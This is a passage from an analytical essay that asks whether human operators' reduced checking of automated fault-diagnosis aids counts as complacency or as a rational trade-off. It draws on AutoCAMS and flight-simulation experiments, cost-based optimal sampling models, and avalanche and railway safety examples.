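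Whether to call these students complacent depends on what counts as a check. If opening a reading is enough, they met the standard and something else must explain their errors. But they fell well short if a check means comparing the reading with the diagnosis, which the verification score did not measure.

### After an earlier failure or a night without sleep

Students who had already seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis made far fewer commission errors. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong final diagnosis (20.5%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). Among the students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. If repeated success reduced attention, errors should have been more common after the longer run. They were half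 as common, though the numbers are too small to show that a longer run reduces errors.

Fuller checking can explain only part of the benefit of an early failure. The researchers report that six of the 11 errors followed incomplete checks, but not how many of those six were made by students who had experienced an earlier failure. Students without that experience made seven more errors than the others, and incomplete checks could account for two to six of those seven. The students who had experienced a failure would have avoided the remaining one to five by paying more attention to readings that both groups opened.

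Sleep loss had a similarly large effect, with seven of 16 students accepting the wrong diagnosis by day but only one of 16 at night. This fits their fuller checking at night, but a five-point difference in the average score seems small beside a sevenfold difference in errors. The five-point difference may have come mostly from a few students who skipped a lot by day, or the tired students may also have read more attentively. The researchers did not give them a recall test, so the second possibility remains open.

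### Faults that the aid did not report

The missed-alarm experiment also tested for omission errors, because AFIRA did not report the tenth and thirteenth faults. Bahner and colleagues found that 80% of the students who had only been told that AFIRA might fail missed the tenth fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages are consistent with eight of ten students and two of 11.

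The difference had almost disappeared by the second unreported fault. In the first group, 22.2% missed it, and in the second group 18.2% did, the same as before. The first group seems to have learned from one unreported fault during the session roughly what the others had learned in training.

Here too, the amount of checking explains less than one might expect. The group that had experienced missed alarms opened more readings per minute and missed fewer faults. But when Bahner and colleagues compared individual students, those who caught the first unreported fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. With so few students, the comparison could easily have failed to detect a real difference, and the count doesn't show which readings each student opened.

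Students who made an omission error were no more likely than the others to make a commission error. If the same careless people had made both kinds of error, the errors should have tended to occur together. Students who had experienced missed alarms also accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who had not.

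## What happens when checking is given an explicit cost?

The AutoCAMS experiments assigned no cost to checks or wrong repairs. Other experimenters have assigned a cost to each check, or calculated the loss that looking at one display causes on another.

An experiment published in *Human Factors* in 1979 compared how often people looked at a varying process with how often an optimal decision model would have looked. The experimenters varied the ratio between the cost of looking and the cost of missing a period when the process was outside its limits. In one version people only monitored the process, and in another they also had to correct it. They had no automated aid, so the results show how people depart from an optimum without one.

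People departed significantly from the optimum in both versions, but they had no general tendency to look too seldom. The size and direction of the error changed with the conditions. The errors were not random, though. When people only monitored the process, everyone's intervals correlated with the optimal ones. When they also had to control it, the correlation was significant in only three of eight cases.

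A person's checking can follow the optimum in this sense and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the best waits in three conditions are 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and a person waits 6, 8 and 12. The correlation is perfect, because every four seconds added to the best wait add two to the person's. In Moray's terms, the person is complacent in the first condition, eutactic in the second and sceptical in the third. An experimenter who ran only the first condition would call this person complacent, even if they had never used automation.

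### Buying clues to a hidden target

In more recent experiments, also without automation, people paid for each piece of information. In *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs* (Juni, Gureckis and Maloney, 2016), participants earned rewards for touching a hidden circular target on a screen. Before each attempt, they could buy clues one at a time. Each clue was a dot placed at random around the target's centre, so the average of several dots was a better guide than one dot.

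An invented version shows how to find the best number of clues. The target is worth 100 points, each dot costs 10, and the dots scatter in each direction with a standard deviation equal to the target's radius. If people touch the exact average of n dots, their chance of hitting the target is

1 − e^(−n/2)

With three dots, the chance of hitting the target is 78%, and the average score is 47.7 points after deducting points for the dots. With five, the chance rises to 92%, but the average falls to 41.8 points. Three dots give the highest average. Someone who buys five is like a sceptical operator, who catches more failures but gets less other work done.

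Juni and colleagues calculated the optimum for two conditions. Participants bought too many clues in one and did not differ significantly from the optimum in the other. The researchers contrasted the overbuying with recent claims that people gather too little information before acting. Participants also took account of how widely the dots had scattered so far, which the ideal rule ignores. They may have done so because they had not fully learned how much the dots usually scattered. *Costly information sampling* (2019) reports that people in a similar pointing task adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but that almost all bought more information than they should have.

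Moray had similarly concluded in 1980 that people generally demand more information than they need. He noted an exception, a 1978 study by Kvålseth in which people took one observation when four would have been best. On balance, these experiments give little support to the idea that people check automation too little because they dislike gathering information of any kind.

We can't conclude much more than that about automation from these results, because every dot in the pointing task improved the estimate, but a check on a reliable machine nearly always finds what the operator expected. People who gather too much information when all of it is useful might still skip a check that finds a fault once in a hundred times.

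### The 1993 task with an eye tracker

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, brought the calculation of costs back to research on automation. They used the flight simulation from the 1993 experiment and first repeated that experiment with an eye tracker, which recorded 30 times a second where people were looking.

Twenty-four people took part, six in each of four groups. As in 1993, the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for one group and at 56.25% for another. For the other two groups, it switched between these levels every ten minutes, starting high for one and low for the other. Everyone worked for two hours, divided into ten-minute blocks.

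The automated task involved four engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal value, the automation normally reset it. If the automation failed, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct the fault by hand. Otherwise, the gauge reset itself and the experimenters recorded a miss without telling the participant.

The group with constant 87.5% automation caught the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges significantly less often than any other group. The 1993 researchers had watched people's eyes only informally and had seen no major difference in how the groups scanned the screen. In the new data, people who left longer gaps between looks tended to catch fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.57.

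In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation stayed at 56.25% reliability had done as badly as those whose automation stayed at 87.5%, but this result did not repeat. This time the 56.25% group did about as well as the groups whose automation varied in reliability. A separate 1993 experiment by May and colleagues had also found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. These results suggest that the level of reliability matters, not only whether it stays constant, though Bagheri and Jamieson thought an unreported detail of the original procedure was the more likely reason for the difference.

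The eye tracker established that the constant 87.5% group looked less than the others, but not that they looked too little.

### A cost for every way of dividing attention

To settle that, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The screen has three windows, one for the gauges, one for tracking and one for fuel. Let x, y and z be the number of looks per second at each of them. Moray had put the shortest look that experienced operators make in real tasks at about half a second. Because the participants were new to the simulation, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) allowed a full second for each look. Assuming that people can look at only one window at a time, this gives

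x + y + z ≤ 1

Each window also has a cost, which depends only on how often the person looks at it. The cost is the share of the job that goes wrong at that rate of looking. For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the person misses. For tracking, it is the share of the time that the aircraft spends outside a target rectangle, and for fuel, the share of the time that the tanks are outside the range of 2,000 to 3,000 gallons. The best way to divide attention is the one that minimises the total:

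total cost = C(gauges) + C(tracking) + C(fuel)

Each cost runs from 1, if the person never looks at the window, to 0, if the person looks at it all the time. The three costs share the same scale to reflect the instruction that the tasks were equally important. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each cost falls along an S-shaped curve. One more look hardly helps at very low rates of looking, because the person still misses almost everything, or at high rates, because there is little left to miss.

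The researchers fitted the curves to data from a pilot study in which people looked at one window at a fixed rate, paced by a metronome. They measured performance at three rates for each window. They made each curve pass through the middle result with about the right slope, then checked that its values at the other two rates fell within the normal variation between trials. The tracking data came from five people and the fuel data from three. The fuel curve is the least certain, because people's success depended heavily on how they chose to operate the pumps.

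The best rates of looking were almost the same for both levels of reliability:

| Window | Automation corrects 87.5% | Automation corrects 56.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 0.232 looks a second (every 4.3 seconds) | 0.228 (every 4.4 seconds) |
| Tracking | 0.651 (every 1.5 seconds) | 0.654 (every 1.5 seconds) |
| Fuel | 0.117 (every 8.5 seconds) | 0.118 (every 8.5 seconds) |

These rates use up the whole second and leave no time to glance at the keyboard, which people regularly did. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore offered the optimum as a reference for comparing people, not as a standard that anyone could meet.

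Under the model, someone who checked at these rates would do almost perfectly on all three tasks. Moray objected that even an optimal operator misses failures while attending to other work. That is true in general, but it accounts for few of the misses here, because a failure lasts ten seconds and the optimal operator looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds.

The model may make the three tasks look more compatible than they are. In another experiment with the same simulation, 16 students monitored the gauges without automation. They caught 96% of malfunctions when this was their only task, and still caught 88% when tracking was a second task and 86% when fuel management was. But their average tracking error rose from 46.5 to 81.5 units when they also had to watch the gauges. Bagheri and Jamieson's cost for tracking would leave out some of this harm, because an aircraft can move further from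 the centre of the rectangle without leaving it.

### Which tasks people neglected

Bagheri and Jamieson then took each participant's rates of looking from the eye-tracking data and read the costs off the curves. These costs are predictions of how badly someone who looked at those rates would do, not measurements of how badly the participants did.

The constant 87.5% group had a significantly higher total cost than any other group, and the whole difference came from the gauges. The groups did not differ significantly in their tracking and fuel costs, or in how well they performed those tasks.

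This helps to answer whether the people who caught more failures in the 1993 experiment were watching the automation too much, a question that experiment left open. Their gauge cost alone could not answer it, because that cost keeps falling the more often someone looks, and would be zero for a person who stared at the gauges for two hours. The harm from watching too much would appear in the other two tasks, and the groups that looked at the gauges more did not do detectably worse on either. With six people in a group, the experiment could have missed a small loss, but there is no sign that the constant 87.5% group gained anything by looking less.

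Total costs were also significantly above the optimum for the constant 56.25% group and for the group whose automation varied from a high start. People in every group tended to look at the tracking window less than the optimum and at the fuel window more. The tracking task was not automated, so reliance on a machine can't explain why people looked at it too little. People in the 1979 experiment also departed from a calculated optimum on work they did entirely by hand.

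Some of these departures may be due to faults in the model. People can probably follow a moving target out of the corner of the eye, and the eye tracker would not record that as a look. Bagheri and Jamieson also assumed that people look at regular intervals, but they expected operators to look at the fuel more often when a tank was close to its limit. They acknowledged that a model like Carbonell's might have suited the fuel task better. Their model also leaves out the extra looks people take after operating a control to see whether it worked.

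### Looking recovered, but detection did not

The constant 87.5% group's gauge cost rose over the first three blocks and then began to fall. By the eighth block, the group was monitoring about as efficiently as the others. Bagheri and Jamieson judged this improvement inconsistent with complacency. They found no support for complacency in the trust ratings either. The four groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the automation, although the experiment had only a small chance of detecting a difference. But across all participants, those who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often and caught fewer failures.

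The recovery is less certain than the low rate of looking. For all the groups together, the change in total cost over time had a p-value of 0.09, so if there were no real change, chance would produce one at least this large about one time in eleven. Bagheri and Jamieson also found no significant difference between the groups in how the time between looks at the gauges changed. The apparent recovery therefore rests on the averages of six people.

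Even if it was real, the first half hour looks much like growing complacency, since people looked at the gauges less and less while the automation worked well. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that they then looked more because they lacked confidence. People in this group tended to give the lowest ratings of their own ability to monitor the gauges. They knew that the automation was imperfect but caught few failures, and may have suspected that they were missing some.

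They were right to suspect it, because the group still detected a significantly smaller share of failures after its rate of looking had caught up. Its members may have looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed, as some of the AutoCAMS students seem to have done with their readings.

Badly timed looks could have the same effect. Suppose someone looks at the gauges every two seconds, ten times in 18 seconds, and then doesn't look again until the 40th second. If this pattern repeats, the person averages one look every four seconds, slightly better than the optimum. But any failure that begins between the 18th and the 30th second will be over before the next look, so the person misses 30% of failures. Someone who looked every four seconds would miss none. The model gives both people the same cost because it uses only the average rate.

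### Why reliability drops out of the optimum

The best checking rates are so similar for good and poor automation because the model bases cost on the share of failures a person misses, not the number. The better automation left two failures in each block and the worse left seven, but missing all of them has a cost of 1 in either case. With both, failures came at random and lasted ten seconds, so a person who checked at a given interval would catch about the same share of them.

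That is a defensible reading of the task in this experiment, because the experimenters told participants that the three tasks were equally important and did not say that the gauges mattered less if the automation was good. As a general rule, though, it leads to absurd results. If the automation failed once a year, people would still have to check the gauges about every four seconds under the model, because a person who missed that one failure would have missed 100% of them.

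Counting the failures themselves gives a different answer. Suppose a person can read all four gauges in one look and looks every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. Two of those looks (3.3%) find a failure with the better automation, and seven (11.7%) do with the worse. If each look costs 5% as much as a missed failure, then under the break-even rule, looking is worthwhile with the worse automation but not with the better.

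By that reasoning, the constant 87.5% group had some reason to look less often than the group with constantly poor automation. Bagheri and Jamieson recognised that people with reliable automation spend more of their looks "looking for nothing". Their model includes this drawback only indirectly, as the chance of missing something in another window. The constant 87.5% group did no better in the other windows, so by looking less its members probably saved effort, which the experiment did not penalise.

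The rewards for looking were also unequal. Jerison and Wing argued in 1963 that detecting a signal encourages people to keep looking for more. Participants in the flight simulation never learned of the failures they missed, so catching one was the only sign that looking had been worthwhile. A person with the better automation could catch at most two failures in ten minutes, while a person with the worse automation could catch up to seven. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this could partly explain why the constant 87.5% group did badly.

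They also suggested that less reliable automation might work better, because it would reward people for watching it. They questioned whether the gauges needed automation at all, since someone who checked them at the optimal rate would catch almost every malfunction without it. But less reliable automation leaves more failures for people to catch. Someone who catches a third of the failures in a block with two leaves an average of 1.3 uncorrected. If there were seven, that person would have to catch 81% to leave as few.

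## Would another benchmark reverse the verdict?

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the AutoCAMS results rule out a rational explanation of reduced checking, namely that people check a reliable aid less because they have little to gain from checking it more. Innes-Jones describes a trade-off of this kind, in which the operator weighs the lower workload from monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. If the Berlin students were making that trade-off well, they were eutactic in Moray's sense (they checked the optimal amount), even though they skipped part of the checklist.

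The experiments give Parasuraman and Manzey a good deal of support, because the participants seem to have had little good reason to skip a check. Opening a reading took one click and a few seconds. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students with an aid opened nearly all the necessary readings and still became more punctual with their carbon dioxide entries, while the manual group hardly improved, so checking did not keep them from their other work. Wrong diagnoses were also easy to recognise. Thirteen of the 14 people in the manual group identified the critical fault by themselves, and the readings unambiguously contradicted AFIRA's diagnosis. Finally, the experimenters had told the students to verify every diagnosis.

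Easy checks and recognisable errors mean that c, the effort a check takes, is small and that d, the chance that a check reveals an error, is close to 1. But the break-even rule also depends on p, the chance that the aid is wrong, and L, the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis. The checklist includes none of these four quantities. It measures how complete a check was, whereas Moray had asked for a comparison with the optimal rate of checking.

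### What a check was worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, because the researchers never put a price on a check or a wrong repair. Suppose a full check costs 10 seconds and a wrong repair costs 100 seconds. The aid is wrong once in 19 faults, which was AFIRA's record in the first experiment (18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one), and a check always exposes the error. The average saving from a check is then

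(1/19) × 100 seconds = 5.3 seconds

which is less than the 10 seconds it costs. Over 19 faults, a student who checks everything spends 190 seconds to avoid losing 100. By this benchmark the student should accept every diagnosis unchecked, and anyone who keeps checking is sceptical.

If a wrong repair wastes 1,000 seconds, the average saving rises to 53 seconds and the student should check every diagnosis. Checking becomes worthwhile once a wrong repair wastes more than 190 seconds, which is 19 times as long as a check takes.

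Ten seconds is a fair guess for how long the simplest checks took. The students spent between three and six seconds on each reading, so two readings took between six and 12. The loss from a wrong repair order is harder to estimate. Such an order prolongs manual control, as Reichenbach and colleagues explain, but some of that time is unavoidable, because a student who catches the error also has to find the real fault and wait 60 seconds for its repair. The avoidable part is the wasted minute, plus any delay before the student realises that the alarm won't turn green. Within the simulation, the loss was probably nearer 100 seconds than 1,000. A student who imagined a crew breathing the cabin air would have put it much higher, and the published instructions don't indicate which view the students should have taken.

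Checks exposed the error less reliably than the calculation assumes. In the first experiment, 24 of the students with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it after opening every necessary reading. If both groups count as having checked, checking exposed the error for 24 of 35 students, or 69%, and the break-even loss rises from 190 seconds to 277. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 77 of 82 students, or 94%. So the error was easy to recognise for people who diagnosed the fault by hand, but harder for people who already had an answer in front of them.

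Those 11 students' behavior is hard to explain as rational, though. They spent ten seconds on the check and got nothing from it. A rational student would either take in what the readings show or skip the check to save time, depending on whether they thought checks were worthwhile. Clicking through the readings without attention wastes time no matter how serious a wrong repair would be, unless the student clicks only to comply with the instructions.

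### When a clean record justifies fewer checks

The students did not know that AFIRA would be wrong once in 19 faults. They had to judge its reliability mostly from its record. One simple way to do this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Someone who starts out regarding every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees n correct diagnoses and no wrong ones, should put the chance that the next one is wrong at

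p = 1/(n + 2)

The table applies this to the same illustrative costs. A check still costs 10 seconds, and again always exposes an error.

| Correct diagnoses so far | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Average saving if a wrong repair costs 100 seconds | Average saving if it costs 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 50 seconds | 500 seconds |
| 5 | 1 in 7 | 14 seconds | 143 seconds |
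| 8 | 1 in 10 | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 18 | 1 in 20 | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 1 second | 10 seconds |

With a loss of 100 seconds, checking is worthwhile after five correct diagnoses but not after 18, so a student who checks at first and later stops makes the best choice both times. An investigator who saw only the clicks would see checking decline as successes accumulated, as it would under learned carelessness. With a loss of 1,000 seconds, the student should keep checking until AFIRA has been right 98 times in a row, which is far more diagnoses than any session included.

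The starting point is unrealistic because it gives an untried aid an even chance of being wrong. The experimenters had described AFIRA as highly reliable, and it had made no mistakes during practice. If a student treats this as equivalent to 18 earlier successes, the estimated chance of an error starts at 1 in 20. Checking is then never worthwhile when the loss is 100 seconds, but it is worthwhile for the first 80 diagnoses when the loss is 1,000 seconds.

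The students did not need to keep checking just to notice if AFIRA became less reliable, because the alarm soon showed whether each diagnosis had been right.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues allows a rough comparison between this benchmark and what students did. For students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start, the estimate after n correct diagnoses is 2/(n + 3). With a loss of 100 seconds, they should have checked 17 of the 20 correct diagnoses that followed, or 85%. Students who saw no early failure should have checked only the first eight, or 40%. The first group actually opened 97.4% of the necessary parameters, and the second opened 92.0%. The second group therefore did more than twice as much checking as is optimal under this benchmark, so it counts as sceptical rather than complacent, even though it fell further short of the checklist.

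The calculation gets the order of the two groups right but otherwise describes the students badly. It predicts that those without an early failure would stop checking in the second block, but their checking did not detectably decline. It also predicts that they would be more likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction. So there is little reason to think that the students were making this trade-off. The calculation does support a narrower objection to Parasuraman and Manzey, that a fall in checking would not have been irrational in itself.

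If a wrong repair wastes more than 210 seconds, the break-even rule and the checklist no longer disagree, and a student with no early failure should check all 20 diagnoses. Whether the students checked too little therefore depends largely on whether a wrong repair was more than about 20 times as bad as a check. Not every cost-based benchmark favours checking reliable automation less. Bagheri and Jamieson found almost the same optimum for good and poor automation because they measured the share of failures that people missed rather than the number missed.

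### Stopping before the end of the checklist

The break-even rule also applies to each step of a check, and the later steps may be worth much less than the first. AutoCAMS has nine possible malfunctions. Suppose AFIRA diagnoses one of the hardest to confirm and, if it is wrong, the other eight are equally likely. The two necessary readings rule out seven of them. The two test actions are meant to rule out the eighth, which produces the same readings as the malfunction AFIRA diagnosed.

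Even if a wrong repair adds 1,000 seconds, opening the readings is worth much more than running the tests. With an error rate of one in 19, the readings save an average of 46 seconds and the tests save 6.6. If the readings take 10 seconds and the tests another 15, the student should open the readings and skip the tests. Most students with the most automated aid tended to do this on the hardest faults. A student who did it every time would score 50% on the checklist for those faults but would be eutactic under the break-even rule.

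This result depends heavily on assuming that all eight errors are equally likely. A diagnostic aid might well be more likely to confuse two faults that produce the same readings. If half of AFIRA's errors were of that kind, the test actions would save 26 seconds on average and would be worth doing. The students had no way to learn which errors were more likely, because AFIRA had made none.

The effort of testing might also explain why students with the other two versions of the aid skipped fewer test actions. They had to control the subsystem by hand during the repair, so opening a valve to test a diagnosis may have done some of that work early. With the most automated version, AFIRA would have done that work for them, so the test was only extra effort. Manzey and colleagues attribute the difference to habit instead, and their data don't separate the two explanations.

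### A score that cannot exceed 100%

Bahner and colleagues describe the verification score as running from 0, for extremely complacent behaviour, to 1, for no complacency at all. Unlike a rate of looking, which can be above or below its optimum, the score cannot exceed its benchmark. It therefore cannot show when people check more than they should, as Moray's sceptical operators do.

As a result, every slip counts as undersampling, and extra readings elsewhere can't offset it. Suppose two operators each verify a diagnosis that requires two readings. One opens a single reading and the other opens three. Together they open four readings, as many as two complete checks require, but their scores are 50% and 100%, for an average of 75%. If the aim is to find out how many diagnoses went unconfirmed, it makes sense that one person's extra reading doesn't offset another's omission. But the average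 can't show whether people generally check too little or vary around the right amount.

Twenty faults with about three steps each require about 60 steps. If students intend to complete every step but randomly forget 2% of them, about 70% of the students will miss at least one. Manzey and colleagues note that almost all the students who had never seen AFIRA fail neglected some checking. This may reflect widespread overreliance on the aid, but ordinary forgetfulness could produce much the same result.

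The highest scores give some idea of how large such slips might be. Students who had seen an early failure, and students who had been awake all night, opened about 97% of the necessary parameters. If the missing 3% is roughly what careful people forget, then about five percentage points of the other groups' 8% shortfall need another explanation. That portion could be larger, because the careful groups may have skipped some steps deliberately.

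Hardly anyone performs a task perfectly for two hours, so the researchers could be almost certain beforehand that each group would average below 100%. The shortfall alone is therefore weak evidence of complacency. The difference between 92.0% and 97.4% is more informative, because both groups had the same training and opportunity to forget, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the optimum. On the illustrative figures, both groups checked too much if a wrong repair wastes 100 seconds and slightly too little if it wastes 1,000.

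An uncapped score could also mislead. If researchers divided the number of readings a student opened by the number required, a student who opened three useless readings would appear to have checked thoroughly. They would do better to report omissions and extra readings separately.

### From sceptical towards eutactic

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. If the benchmark counts only the necessary readings, this was a move from sceptical towards eutactic in Moray's terms, and the researchers called it optimisation. On average, though, the students were never fully eutactic, because they also skipped some necessary readings from the start.

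In this case, changing the benchmark reverses the verdict without any invented figures. On the relevant-parameter score that Bahner and colleagues used in 2008, the decline in verification would count as growing complacency. Manzey and colleagues discuss both interpretations. They first take the decline as support for their laboratory's earlier finding that people verify less over time, then describe it as a way to make verification less demanding without harming diagnosis.

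The evidence that checking fewer readings did no harm is limited, because it comes from faults that AFIRA had diagnosed correctly, where accepting the diagnosis was always right. When AFIRA was wrong, 18 of the 42 students accepted its answer. Nobody knows whether the readings they had stopped opening would have alerted any of them to the error.

Whether dropping those readings was optimal also depends on how much time a wrong repair wastes. An extra reading is useful when the aid is wrong and the operator has overlooked the contradiction in the necessary readings. In the first experiment, 11 of the 35 students who had checked overlooked it. Suppose that an extra reading takes four seconds and would alert half of the people who overlook the contradiction. If the aid is wrong one time in 19, the reading saves an average of 0.8 seconds when a wrong repair wastes 100 seconds, and 8.3 seconds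 when it wastes 1,000. The students were therefore right to drop the reading in the first case, where it saves less time than it takes. In the second case it was worth keeping, and the supposedly sceptical students were closer to the optimum in the first block than two hours later.

### The instruction to verify every diagnosis

Parasuraman and Manzey can reply that none of this matters, because the experimenters told the students to check every diagnosis. That instruction is itself a standard, and applying it doesn't require estimating an error rate or the cost of a repair. The students clearly fell short of it on some faults.

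This reply shows that the students did less than the experimenters had asked, but not that they had no good reason to. People sometimes break a rule because they correctly judge that it isn't worth following in a particular case. To rule out a rational explanation, Parasuraman and Manzey would also need to show that the students had enough to gain from obeying. The students' flat payment gave them no reason to obey, and the published procedures mention no penalty for skipping a check.

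The instruction could still have given the students a reason to check, as evidence about the stakes. The experimenters knew the simulation far better than the students did. If they recommended a 10-second check on every diagnosis from an aid they called highly reliable, a student could infer that a wrong repair must cause a large loss. At an error rate of one in 19, the advice makes sense only if that loss is more than 190 seconds. A student who trusted the experimenters should therefore have given more weight to the higher estimate of the loss, and on that estimate the students did check too little. But the students knew they were in an experiment, and might have taken the warning as a routine part of the briefing.

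A rule can also keep people from feeling too safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Urs Gruber (2004) makes this point about ski guides in *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain*. A slope with a 1 in 20 chance of an avalanche is far more dangerous than the safety rules allow, but on average people can ski it 19 times out of 20 without incident. Someone who sees others cross safely may start to doubt the rules. Under the rule of succession, the estimated risk after 18 safe crossings is still 1 in 20. A skier who reasons well would not cross at that risk, but many people would feel safe after 18 successes.

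Railway workers near Doncaster made a similar misjudgement in a 2015 near miss, which the consultancy Aerossurance describes from a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. The team had walked back along the line without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. Afterwards, they all agreed that complacency had played a part. One safe walk is almost no evidence about an accident that might happen once in a thousand walks. Innes-Jones distinguishes people who fail to perceive a risk from those who perceive it correctly and accept it. The break-even rule can justify the second group's choice but not the first's, because the first group's estimate of p is wrong.

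In a real spacecraft or control room, the operator does the work of checking, while the crew or the public may suffer most of the loss from a wrong repair. An operator who considers only their own effort and losses will check less than everyone else would want. An instruction to verify can correct for this, much as the airline's taxi checklist was meant to protect the passengers as well as the pilots.

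Still, an instruction can require too much checking. If operators use their time best by leaving some diagnoses unchecked, then a person who obeys a rule to check them all is sceptical and will neglect something else. Calling those who break the rule complacent would blame them for a fault in the design of their work, a mistake that Moray and Inagaki warned against.

The avalanche rules that Gruber describes avoid some of this problem because they vary with the danger. In Werner Munter's method, a guide starts with the hazard level in the daily avalanche bulletin, considers the terrain, group size and any precautions, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Gruber proposed judging guides' decisions in a training simulation by this method as well as by whether they set off an avalanche, so a guide could fail the standard without setting one off. The AutoCAMS students had a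 much cruder instruction, which applied equally to a fault they could confirm with two readings and to one that also required two test actions.
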